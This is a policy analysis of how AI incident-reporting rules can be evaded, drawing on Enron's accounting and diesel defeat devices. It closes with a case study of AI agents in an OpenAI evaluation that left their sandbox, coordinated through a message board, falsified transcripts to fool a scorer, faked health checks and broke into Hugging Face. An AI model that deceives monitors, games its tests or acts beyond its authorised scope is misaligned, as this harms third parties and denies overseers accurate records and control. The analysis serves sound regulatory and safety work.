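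The Commission follows its examples of indirect causes with two limits. The system must have been in use for its intended purpose or in a reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the incident must not be due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". The software firm in the hospital case could argue that, because an instruction required a radiologist to verify every result, the doctor's failure to do so was an unexpected error. If authorities accepted this, the second limit would exclude most of the cases the examples include, because almost every indirect cause involves somebody else's mistake.

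Relying on the program is better read as an expected error, since hospitals buy such programs to rely on them. EU medical device law, which the Commission quotes in a footnote, is clearer because its definition of an incident includes user errors that result from a product's ergonomic features, as well as inadequate information from the manufacturer. A drafter could adapt this by counting a user's error whenever the system's design, speed or instructions made it more likely.

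A company could add a human approval step mainly to have someone to blame. A recruiter who confirms 400 automated rejections an hour has nine seconds for each. To test whether reviewers really check the decisions, an authority can ask how often they overrule the system. If they changed two of the last 10,000 decisions, the system may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving almost everything without checking. The company can find out which by inserting some obviously wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch.

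Terms of use create a similar opportunity, because the developer writes them. A developer could forbid medical questions, leave the chatbot able to answer them, and then blame any injury on the user's breach. The Commission's reference to foreseeable misuse should defeat this argument if the developer's logs record 50,000 medical questions a week. A rule can remove any doubt by stating that a breach of terms does not affect attribution, and that a use counts as foreseeable once the developer has seen it happen.

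Under SB 53, harm can sometimes be linked to a model even when a third party commits a crime. The law treats expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk, although a criminal would have to release the weapon. But the developer could still dispute whether the help was material. The law also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion adds nothing on a strict reading, because the definition already requires a material contribution. It could still encourage a developer to argue that its agent only sent a command and a database program deleted the customer's records. Developers could make that argument in most cases involving agents, because agents do nearly all their work through other software.

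No public case shows an AI developer avoiding a report by any of these arguments.

### Enron's partnerships

Enron went much further in assigning its problems to somebody else. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) describes how the company kept debt in partnerships that its own staff managed. All three were Enron directors investigating their own company, and several main participants refused to give them full interviews.

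Under American accounting rules of the time, a company could leave a special purpose entity, a business set up for a particular deal, out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested an amount equal to at least 3% of its assets, and kept that money at risk. For an entity with $100 million of assets, an outsider could invest $3 million while the company lent or guaranteed the other $97 million. The company would bear almost all of any large loss, but its balance sheet would show none of the entity's debt.

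From 1993 to 1996, Enron shared control of a $500 million investment partnership called JEDI with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Because control was joint, Enron did not have to show JEDI's debt on its books. In 1997 it wanted to buy out CalPERS, so it had to find another partner or start showing the debt. It helped Michael Kopper, an employee who reported to Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, form a new entity called Chewco to buy CalPERS's share.

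Chewco did not meet the conditions. In November 2001, Enron corrected its accounts for Chewco and for LJM1, a partnership that Fastow managed:

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction in net income | Debt added to the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million | $685 million |
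| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million | $628 million |

The correction removed $508 million, or 19% of the reported income, over the four years. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month after announcing the correction.

In other deals, Enron reported that an outside party would cover losses on its investments, but only Enron had a substantial stake in that party. Powers and colleagues believed that these deals inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion in just over a year.

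Only some of this was creative compliance. Powers and colleagues found that many of the largest deals were apparently designed to improve the accounts rather than transfer risk, but they attributed the incorrect accounting for Chewco and LJM1 to apparent mistakes. According to Oil and Gas Investor, the head of Enron's auditor, Andersen, said that its team seemed not to have received critical information about Chewco, the larger entity. If so, concealment played a part too. But the rule was weak even without misconduct, because Enron could lawfully have kept the debt off its books by finding a genuine outsider to put in 3% and take control.

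The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting rules, replaced the test in January 2003. According to IAS Plus' *FASB adopts new VIE (ex-SPE) consolidation rules*, it raised the 3% to 10% and required a further assessment even above that level. More importantly, when ownership was unclear, the company that stood to gain or lose most from the entity now had to include it in its accounts. Cheney's *Post-Enron rules on SPEs could wallop Wall Street* reported that the change would bring almost $400 billion of assets onto the balance sheets of 138 companies.

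FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) based the test more closely on actual control. A company now has to include an entity if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's results and bears significant losses or receives significant benefits. Companies can still argue about who has that power, but a sponsor can no longer avoid including an entity merely by finding someone else to own a small percentage.

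### Who controls an AI system

SB 53 also contains a control test, but uses it to measure a company's size, by counting the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control) toward the $500 million threshold for large developers. The duty to report falls only on the "frontier developer", the person that trained the model. A group could therefore train its models in one subsidiary and run its chatbot in another. Staff at the second would probably see an incident first, but their company would have no duty to report it. Applying the affiliate test to the reporting duty would close this gap if the rule also treated what one company in the group knows as known to the others.

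A group might even argue that it contains no frontier developer. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another continues the training with the same amount. The finished model has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, but the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used". Each subsidiary could say that it used only half. California could reply that the law counts the original training run and any later changes toward a model's computing power, so the second subsidiary is responsible for the total. The text does not clearly settle which of them is right.

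This also matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A company that adapts one with a little extra training could deny that it is a frontier developer, while the original developer could say that the altered model is no longer one of "its" models. The original developer also has no logs of what other people do with the weights and cannot take them back, so control is a poor guide to who should report. A drafter could require whoever operates the model to report, and also require the original developer to report if it learns that a model it released, altered or not, contributed to a serious incident. Reports from the public are a weak substitute in California, because the state only has to review reports from developers.

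The EU deals with contractors more simply. DLA Piper notes that a company can be the provider of a system developed on its behalf, so hiring someone else to write the software doesn't remove the duty. A company that substantially modifies a system can also become a provider.

The General Order binds only companies that NHTSA has named and served, currently 106. If a robotaxi company moved its fleet to a new subsidiary, the subsidiary would not have to report until NHTSA added it. But the order covers vehicle makers, equipment makers and operators separately, so the company that made the cars or the software would still have to report if it was on the list. This overlap makes the rule harder to avoid by reorganising a business, but several companies may have to deal with the same crash.

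### When everyone assumes someone else has reported

The companies involved in an AI incident often know different things about it. If a patient dies, for example, the hospital knows about the death, the software firm knows which version of the program was running, and only the model developer can examine the model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies reporting in nine industries and recommends collecting reports from several parties when knowledge is split this way.

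American data on collisions between aircraft and wildlife provide a numerical example of overlapping reporting duties. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere, so some duplicates were useful. But the staff who reported collisions had little reason to hide them, so the figures don't show how well overlapping duties work on companies that would prefer not to report.

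Under the Commission's draft, a hospital or other deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider within 24 hours and then tell the distributor or importer and the authorities. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The draft doesn't define an answer, so a provider could claim that an automatic email counts as one. The hospital might then assume that the provider was preparing the full report, while the provider had decided that the doctor was to blame. The authority should at least have the hospital's first notice, if the hospital recognised the death as an AI incident.

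The model developer has its own duty under Article 55. The software firm could blame the model, and the model developer could blame how the firm used it. With a test of contribution, an authority could hold both companies to their duties without deciding which was to blame.

NHTSA has tried two ways of handling crashes that more than one company could report. Its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) required manufacturers to report a crash even if another company had already done so, and even if they were not responsible for operating the vehicle. Since June 2025, one report has been enough unless another company has materially different information. Each company must either report the crash or ensure that another appropriate company has done so, which means that a company cannot defend a failure to report by saying it assumed another company had reported the crash.

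However, the order does not explain how a company should check whether another company has already reported a crash. NHTSA updates its public data monthly, but the most serious crashes must be reported within five days, so the company generally has to ask the other company directly. It also needs to know what the other company reported to tell whether its own information is different, and part of that report may be confidential. Consumer Reports (2025) criticised the revised order for not doing enough about underreporting, but there is no evidence that any crash has gone unreported because companies relied on each other.

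The invented figures below show how large the gap could be. Three companies are involved in each of 1,000 incidents, and each company independently remembers its duty 90% of the time. In the third row, each company also has a 50% chance of assuming, without checking, that another has reported.

| Rule | Incidents reported | Reports filed |
|---|---|---|
| One named company must report | 900 | 900 |
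| All three must report | 999 | 2,700 |
| Any one may report, and companies often assume that another has | 834 | 1,350 |
| One named company reports; the next must obtain its report number or file instead, and so on | 999 | 999 |

Sharing the duty loosely among three companies works worse here than giving it to one. Requiring all three to file would take 5,400 hours at NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report, compared with about 2,000 under the last rule, plus the time spent exchanging numbers. The last rule would work less well if all three companies relied on the same faulty alarm or the same lawyer, because their failures would no longer be independent.

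NHTSA already gives each report an identification number, so it could require any company that doesn't file to have the report's number before its own deadline. The company should also see enough of the report to know what is missing. Where trade secrets prevent this, the company could send the authority a short supplement without seeing the report.

### The price of a wider net

A broad test of contribution will include some events in which the AI system played a small part. Adding "material" would exclude them but also give the developer back its best argument. A drafter could instead ask whether the system's output or action formed part of the events that led to the harm, "whether or not a person's decision, mistake or crime was also necessary". This test would include the wrong scan analysis and the factory alarm, but not a chatbot that the doctor had used that morning to write an email.

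Requiring companies to report allegations costs more for chatbots than for cars. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a witness, and the General Order's severity threshold excludes many minor cases, whereas anyone can blame a chatbot for an illness or a lost job. Suppose a developer receives 50,000 allegations of serious harm a year, of which 500 are well founded, and each report costs $1,000. Reporting them all would cost $50 million, or $100,000 for each real case. Suppose the developer could instead leave out allegations where its records show no related conversation or action, and 5,000 remained. If the records were complete, the cost would fall to $10,000 per real case. The developer would check only whether contact had occurred and would not judge whether its system was to blame.

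Companies will dispute the cause less if a report does not count against them. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models includes a statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Other rules could easily copy this statement, but it does not stop an injured person's lawyer from using the facts in the report, so a developer facing a large claim will still have a reason to blame the doctor.

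## Writing exceptions: what emissions rules show

A company that cannot dispute an incident's cause or severity may still claim an exception. Most reporting rules need exceptions, because otherwise they would cover events that nobody wants reported. But the company usually decides whether an exception applies. Car emissions law provides a long record of what companies do in that position. It banned devices that weaken a car's pollution controls, with an exception for protecting the engine, and courts still disagree about which devices need the exception.

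### Passing in the laboratory and failing on the road

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which damage people's health. For years the EU approved new cars with a fixed laboratory test. *GSMB Invest* (2022), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the test as four identical urban driving cycles followed by one extra-urban cycle. Carmakers knew in advance how fast the car would go, for how long and at roughly what temperature. An engineer could therefore tune the pollution controls to work well under those conditions and much less well under others, and the car would still pass.

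Carmakers had commercial reasons to weaken emissions controls outside the test. One common control, exhaust gas recirculation, feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature and so reduces NOx. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, the English judge Cockerill (2026) explains that recirculation also tends to increase fuel consumption and soot, which can clog valves and coolers. Another system treats the exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue, and carmakers did not want customers to have to refill the tank between services. Weaker controls outside the test could save fuel or AdBlue without affecting the test result.

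*Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (2014), a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, estimated that cars built to Euro 6, then the EU's newest standard, emitted on average seven times the NOx limit on the road. That is about 560 milligrams per kilometre, against a limit of 80. A few cars did much better than the rest, so the technology for cleaner driving already existed.

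Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) of West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment, under an ICCT contract. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today (2015).

Neither study proved that anyone had cheated. If regulators test cars only in a laboratory, engineers will concentrate on reducing emissions there, and high emissions elsewhere may reflect a gap in the rule's coverage that nobody set out to exploit. Volkswagen's high emissions, however, turned out to be the result of fraud.

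### Volkswagen's concealment

American law starts from a neutral term. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 86.1803-01*, an auxiliary emission control device is any part of the design, including software, that senses something such as speed or temperature in order to change how the pollution controls work. Such a device is a banned defeat device if

it weakens the controls in normal driving AND NOT exception

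The exceptions cover devices that protect the vehicle from damage or accidents, devices needed only to start the engine, some devices in emergency vehicles, and conditions that the official tests substantially include.

Volkswagen's engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the engineers realised they could not meet the NOx limit with a car that enough people would buy. They wrote software that recognised the published test cycles and ran the emissions controls fully during a test. On the road, the software cut the controls back so far that the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

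Volkswagen hid this software and lied about it instead of claiming an exception for it. In 2014, its engineers made the software better at recognising a test by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, and staff told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions. After the West Virginia study, employees spent more than 18 months giving regulators innocent technical explanations that they knew were false. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* records that the company admitted the truth in September 2015, after the Board and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded an explanation.

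Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. By July 2026 the scandal had cost the company more than €32 billion in fines and damages, according to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

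This was illegal concealment, and a better-worded exception would not have prevented it. American rules already required applicants to describe every auxiliary device and justify in detail any that weakened the emissions controls (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). A company willing to lie can still leave a device off the list. But a duty to disclose forces it to lie if it wants to keep the device secret, and prosecutors can often prove a false statement more easily than they can win an argument about engineering.

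### Thermal windows and the engine-protection exception

The EU's definition of a defeat device is close to the American one. Its main exception covers devices that a car needs for "protecting the engine against damage or accident" and for running safely. Carmakers relied on this exception to justify software that runs exhaust gas recirculation fully only within a certain temperature range, called a thermal window, and reduces it outside that range. The official test was done at a mild temperature inside the window, but much European driving happens in colder weather.

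This is closer to creative compliance than to Volkswagen's original fraud, because carmakers could point to words in the regulation that seemed to permit it and regulators knew about the practice. One disputed window was in the update Volkswagen issued to replace its illegal software, which the German approval authority had examined and allowed. According to the Austrian court that heard the case, recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres, and fell gradually to zero outside those limits. The car dealer being sued replied that every maker of diesel cars of that generation used such a window.

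The EU's highest court first narrowed the exception in December 2020, in case C-693/18. It held that software which improves a car's performance in the approval test is a defeat device even if the same improvement sometimes occurs on the road (Sidley, 2021). It also held that the exception covers only sudden and exceptional damage, not clogging and ageing, which are foreseeable results of driving. This ruled out the carmakers' most natural argument, because recirculated exhaust clogs parts gradually.

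In July 2022 the court decided three cases about the Volkswagen update, including *GSMB Invest*. It worked through the wording almost term by term:

| Term | Argument for the thermal window | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | This means the conditions of the approval test | It means real driving conditions usual in the EU, including temperatures below 15°C |
| Engine | A clogged valve can damage the engine | The recirculation valve, its cooler and the particulate filter are not themselves part of the engine |
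| Damage | The word does not cover only sudden events | Only an immediate risk that creates a specific hazard during driving counts |
| "and" | Deposits can cause a sudden loss of power | The device must both protect the engine and be needed for safe operation |
| Need | Regulators should consider the technology of the time and its cost | No other technical solution may have been available at approval, and expense is no excuse |

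The court then added a limit that is not in the regulation's text. Even a device that meets all these conditions is illegal if it operates for most of the year under normal driving conditions. *Software in diesel vehicles* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) explains that the exception might otherwise apply more often than the ban. The court inferred this limit from the regulation's purpose, much as judges do when applying general anti-avoidance rules in tax law.

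The limit is sensible, but it creates another cut-off. The dealer said the software measured the air entering the engine, which is about 5°C warmer than the air outside. By the dealer's account, full recirculation therefore continued down to 10°C outside and stopped completely only at −5°C. Germany's average annual temperature is 10.4°C, slightly above the dealer's 10°C figure. The court relied on the Austrian court's figure of 15°C because national courts decide the facts under EU procedure. Volkswagen repeated the 10°C figure after the ruling and said the judgment confirmed its legal position (Insurance Journal, 2022).

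Suppose that 65% of driving in a city takes place below 15°C and 48% below 10°C. A window that starts at 15°C would fail the court's test, while one that starts at 10°C would pass. A carmaker could choose the starting temperature to pass the test. It would still have to show an immediate danger and the lack of any alternative, so the limit on frequency works best alongside those conditions.

### The same words in an English court

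In July 2026 the High Court in London interpreted the same definition much more narrowly in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). About 1.6 million owners had sued many carmakers over roughly 40 alleged devices, and the trial covered sample cars from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Nobody alleged that these cars contained Volkswagen's software. The judge rejected most of the allegations and upheld only a few, including one about a coolant setting in some Mercedes cars, which the company had removed in 2015, and one about fuel injection in some older Peugeots and Citroëns.

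The result depended largely on how the courts read the words "for the purpose of". The regulation covers a device that senses temperature or another parameter "for the purpose of" changing how the pollution controls work. The court in Luxembourg found it enough that Volkswagen's software sensed temperature in order to change the recirculation and made it less effective in normal driving. The English judge also required that the device sense some feature of the test, and that its purpose be to make the controls work better when it detects that feature. On that reading, a thermal window that engineers chose for other reasons is not a defeat device, so the carmaker never has to justify it under the exception.

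By Cockerill's account, both sides asked for a great deal. The owners' position would have banned even a tiny, momentary reduction in recirculation that happened only at −10°C, making almost every diesel car of the period illegal. Some of the carmakers came close to claiming complete freedom as long as the car passed the test.

The law firm Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) reports that the judge declined to follow *GSMB Invest*, which does not bind English courts because it came after Brexit. She found that it rested on a factual error by the Austrian court and that its legal reasoning had flaws. Lawyers for the owners objected that she had departed from established EU case law, according to the Global Legal Post's *High Court finds largely for manufacturers in ‘behemoth’ diesel emissions litigation*. Both sides were considering appeals. The judge also found that more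 of the allegations would have succeeded under a broader definition, but that most would still have failed, for example because a device operated only in unusual conditions.

The European approach is safer for an incident definition. Suppose a developer's software stops logging an agent's actions whenever traffic is heavy. An authority can count the unlogged actions, but it would need internal documents, which may not exist, to prove why the developer designed the software that way. A drafter should therefore define the event by its effect and require a developer that claims an exception to explain the purpose of its design. The definition should also exclude trivial effects, or it will be too broad, like the owners' reading, which would have banned nearly every car.

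Under both rulings, a risk to the engine has to be immediate. The High Court would also have made the carmakers prove any exception they relied on. That burden matters because the evidence is so hard to interpret that the side that has to prove its case will often lose. Even with extensive laboratory and road tests, the court found no entirely satisfactory way to isolate how much one software setting had changed a car's emissions.

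### Measuring on the road

Since 2017, the EU has required new types of car to pass a laboratory test and a test on public roads, which uses portable equipment like that in the West Virginia study. At first, it allowed diesel cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, and later reduced the allowance. Traffic, hills and the driver's behaviour make each trip different, so software cannot recognise the test by matching a published sequence of speeds. But the road test still applies only within set ranges of temperature and altitude, and a carmaker could tune its emissions controls to those ranges.

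The EU also began requiring carmakers to give the approval authority a file on each car's auxiliary strategies, the settings that change the pollution controls under particular conditions. Carmakers must explain what triggers each strategy and why it is necessary. Such disclosure does little if the authority accepts the explanation too readily. Before this requirement, carmakers already had to explain how exhaust gas recirculation worked at low temperatures and how this affected emissions, and the German authority still approved the thermal window.

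American regulators have similar powers. The Code of Federal Regulations lets the EPA test heavy vehicles under any conditions it would reasonably expect in normal use. Volkswagen's settlement went further and required the company to test its own cars on the road with portable equipment.

Cars approved before the European road test performed badly in later checks. The ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx* examined 1,400 tests by government authorities under controlled conditions. Emissions were above the level the ICCT considers suspicious in 85% of tests on Euro 5 cars and 77% of tests on Euro 6 cars from before the road test. Roadside measurements have since found much lower NOx from diesel cars approved under the new rules. The road test probably explains much of the drop, but exhaust treatment improved in the same years and the scandal had made carmakers more careful, so the comparison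 does not isolate the test's effect.

The ICCT goes further and treats extreme emissions, at least three times the limit in most of its tests, as a sign that an illegal device is "almost certainly present". That inference is too strong for a court that requires proof of purpose, and even under the EU court's reading a device might qualify for an exception. High readings are more useful as a reason to demand an explanation. In the United States, once the EPA has selected a car design for investigation, the manufacturer must show that the design does not unnecessarily weaken the pollution controls, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011).

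### Drafting an exception

A drafter should state the purpose of an exception. The EU regulation's exception for protecting the engine against damage did not specify whether the damage had to be sudden. Carmakers could therefore include slow clogging until the court excluded it in 2020. If the text had referred to "a sudden failure that would endanger people in or near the car", few carmakers could have defended a thermal window that operated on an ordinary autumn morning. A stated purpose also helps honest engineers, who may otherwise not know whether wear counts as damage.

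A company that claims an exception should have to prove that it applies. Suppose a developer excludes 100 events in a year, and its records support the exclusion in 60 cases, contradict it in 10 and leave the other 30 uncertain. The authority will receive 10 reports if it has to prove that an event was reportable, but 40 if the developer has to prove the exception. Putting the burden of proof on the developer also gives it a reason to keep better records, because missing evidence counts against it.

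The rule should require the company to disclose each use of an exception, because the authority cannot question a claim it doesn't know about. For most events, a short log entry and a regular count are enough, since requiring a full report for every excluded event would make the exception pointless. The authority can then ask for details of a sample. It also needs the power to reject a claim, and should publish its reasons when it accepts an important one, so that other companies cannot quietly rely on a lenient decision.

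Finally, an exception should not apply where it would cover most of a system's normal operation. The drafter has to define "most", as the argument over 10 and 15°C shows. For a thermal window, the best measure would be the share of kilometres that people drive outside it, since a car parked on a cold night emits nothing. For an AI system, the measure could be the share of tasks or users.

Together, these conditions might read:

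> A developer need not report an event covered by this exception if the developer shows that reporting it would cause the harm the exception is meant to prevent. The developer must record the claim and the reasons for it within five days and include the event in its quarterly count. The exception does not apply to a system if it would cover more than half of the tasks the system performs in normal use.

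### Tests, research and trade secrets

AI developers need some exception for tests, because they deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour to find it and might test less if they had to file a full report each time. California's law already excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. But the need for testing does not justify excluding harm to people outside the test, so the exception should end when the effects leave the test environment, whatever the developer intended. For example, it should not apply if a developer tests whether an agent will steal passwords and the agent takes real ones from another company's server. The developer should also have to register an evaluation before it starts, so that it cannot relabel an embarrassing event as a test afterwards.

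The drafter should base the limit on frequency on how much of the system's activity is testing, rather than on how many of the reported cases come from tests. A developer that looks hard for deception may find 990 cases in tests and 10 in ordinary use. If the rule removed the exception because it covered 99% of the cases, it would punish the developer for testing thoroughly. A system used mostly to serve customers is not mainly under test, even if its developer calls the product experimental.

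The same measure works for research use. The EU AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company might keep calling a chatbot a "research preview" when five million people are using it for work and personal advice. If 95% of the conversations have nothing to do with a study, the company should not be able to claim a research exception for harm to its users. A university laboratory that runs a model on a closed network could still claim it.

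Trade secrets justify withholding details from competitors, but seldom from the authority. A developer might reasonably want to hide how it trained a model or which security weakness an intruder used, but it can send those details to the authority in confidence and still report the date, the harm and the system involved. California's rules for published safety documents are a useful example. A developer that removes information must say what kind it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. If a developer marks nearly every page of every report as secret, the authority should make it justify each claim of secrecy separately.

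## A definition applied to a real event: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

California's exception for evaluations had its first public test about six months after SB 53 took effect. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was hurt, and the state's emergency services office judged that OpenAI did not have to report it.

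### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, and switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, then to reach the internet, and finally to get into Hugging Face.

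Three outside researchers later examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices: Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on the shared message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The California Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions in five days.

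| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May and June | Agents in OpenAI's training runs start leaving messages for one another and reach the internet |
| 8 July | Agents in the ExploitGym evaluation set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
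| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 10 August | California legislators hold a hearing |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |

### The categories that require harm

Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the event with SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, though a single injury is enough in the loss-of-control category. The agents injured nobody and the financial damage was limited, so none of the three applies.

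The injury requirement makes reporting depend partly on luck. If the agents had looked for their answers on a hospital's server and injured a patient by interrupting treatment, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control. Yet the way the agents escaped, and the weakness this revealed in OpenAI's safeguards, would have been the same.

Even if someone had been injured, OpenAI could have disputed whether it had lost control. At the August hearing, its witness told legislators that loss of control depends on several factors, including whether a model was still pursuing the objective it was given and whether people could contain it. An agent trying to pass its test by breaking into another company is arguably still pursuing its objective. But one agent wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, and OpenAI did not begin stopping the evaluation until 19 July.

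### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

That leaves the fourth category, which requires no injury. It applies if a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and if the further conditions about evaluations and catastrophic risk are met. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met the deception condition. But they noted that deception is hard to define and that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI knew yet whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

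The August investigation provided much of the missing evidence. Wijk and colleagues had access to about 1,300 transcripts, the records of each agent's reasoning and actions. In at least 20% of them, the agent expressed a clear interest in tampering with its own transcript. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained a falsified record, in which the agent appeared to run one command but had run another or altered the result. All the falsified records the researchers found were small trials of the method, though they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

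The agents were mainly trying to fool the program that scored their answers. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents put days of work into defeating a check that did not exist. A developer's lawyer could reasonably argue that an imaginary check is not part of its "controls or monitoring". One could also reasonably reply that SB 53 covers deception used "to subvert" controls, which describes an aim and does not require success.

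The agents' attempts to get past real security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI, including by faking routine health checks on OpenAI's systems, are better evidence. These attempts were usually shortsighted, aimed at whatever blocked the agent's next step. Agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, but the fourth category does not require a model to deceive a person. A company monitors thousands of agents mostly through software, so a model that fools the software has deceived the company in the way that matters for safety.

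The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts because no team could have read them all in six days. They warn that the model made mistakes and often accepted the agents' view of events. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Even so, it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the falsified records. After the August findings, it looks more likely than not that the deception condition was met, so the July analysis now seems too cautious on this point.

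The two August reports differ on motive, which affects this condition. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to look up solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that most agents seemed to focus more on learning how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Studying a scorer in order to mislead it is much closer to what SB 53 describes than stealing an answer, which is cheating but need not involve deceiving anyone.

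A developer could not have settled the matter on the day it discovered the breach. The researchers used about $400,000 of computing credits and substantially revised their findings on each of two return visits. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena object to conditions that require a developer to understand an incident before it has to report it. Here a developer would have had to investigate before it knew whether it had to report, although a report is supposed to start the investigation.

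### The evaluation exception

SB 53's exception covers deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking of particular programs, not deception of OpenAI. News reports made the exception sound broader. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

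It would be odd to say that the test was designed to make agents get past OpenAI's controls, because the instructions ruled that out. They told each agent to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents also recognised the limit, and one wrote that the user had authorised only the "target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI's best counterargument would be that the test was looking for this behaviour because hacking always involves getting past controls, but the instructions allowed only one way of doing so.

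The exception is even less useful for excluding what happened earlier. In May, an agent left the first known message for other agents during a training run, when OpenAI was changing the model's behaviour rather than measuring it. If deception had occurred there, OpenAI could have excluded it as part of an evaluation only by treating training as a kind of evaluation.

### Did the breach demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe?

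The last condition is that the model acted "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy. They point out that almost every improvement in a model's abilities increases the damage it could do, and that a break-in with no injuries and limited losses falls far short of mass death or a billion dollars of destruction.

Several experts took a more serious view. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …*, quotes two who thought the models had probably reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's own safety policy, the point at which the company had promised to halt development. One of them acknowledged that this was open to dispute, because the policy refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the agents might not have found the most severe kind. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", as did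 one of the outside investigators in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could cause enough harm. The breach was a small-scale attack of this kind. If 700 agents can break into a technology company without anyone directing them, similar agents could plausibly break into a power company.

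But "increased" requires a comparison, and SB 53 does not specify one, so a developer could choose whichever suits it. The breach was strong evidence of a greater risk than the public knew about in June, but it might have added less to what OpenAI's own tests had already found about the models' hacking ability.

A developer could also argue that no single act was both deceptive and dangerous. SB 53 requires that the model deceive the developer, and that the deceptive conduct itself demonstrate the increased risk. The falsified records were deceptive, but most were harmless trials, and the victim of the dangerous break-in was Hugging Face, not the developer. This is a narrow reading, since the agents falsified records and attacked Hugging Face as part of the same effort to cheat.

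The conditions are cumulative, so one doubtful condition can outweigh strong evidence on the others. Suppose that in July a lawyer had put the chance of proving deception at 50%, of defeating the evaluation exception at 80%, and of proving increased catastrophic risk at 30%. If the three were independent, the chance that the event was reportable would be

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 12%

If the August findings then raised the chance of proving deception to 80%, the total would rise only to about 19%. These numbers are invented, but in the real event, too, the investigation strengthened the case on deception and left the condition about catastrophic risk as uncertain as before.

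### What the state and the legislators said

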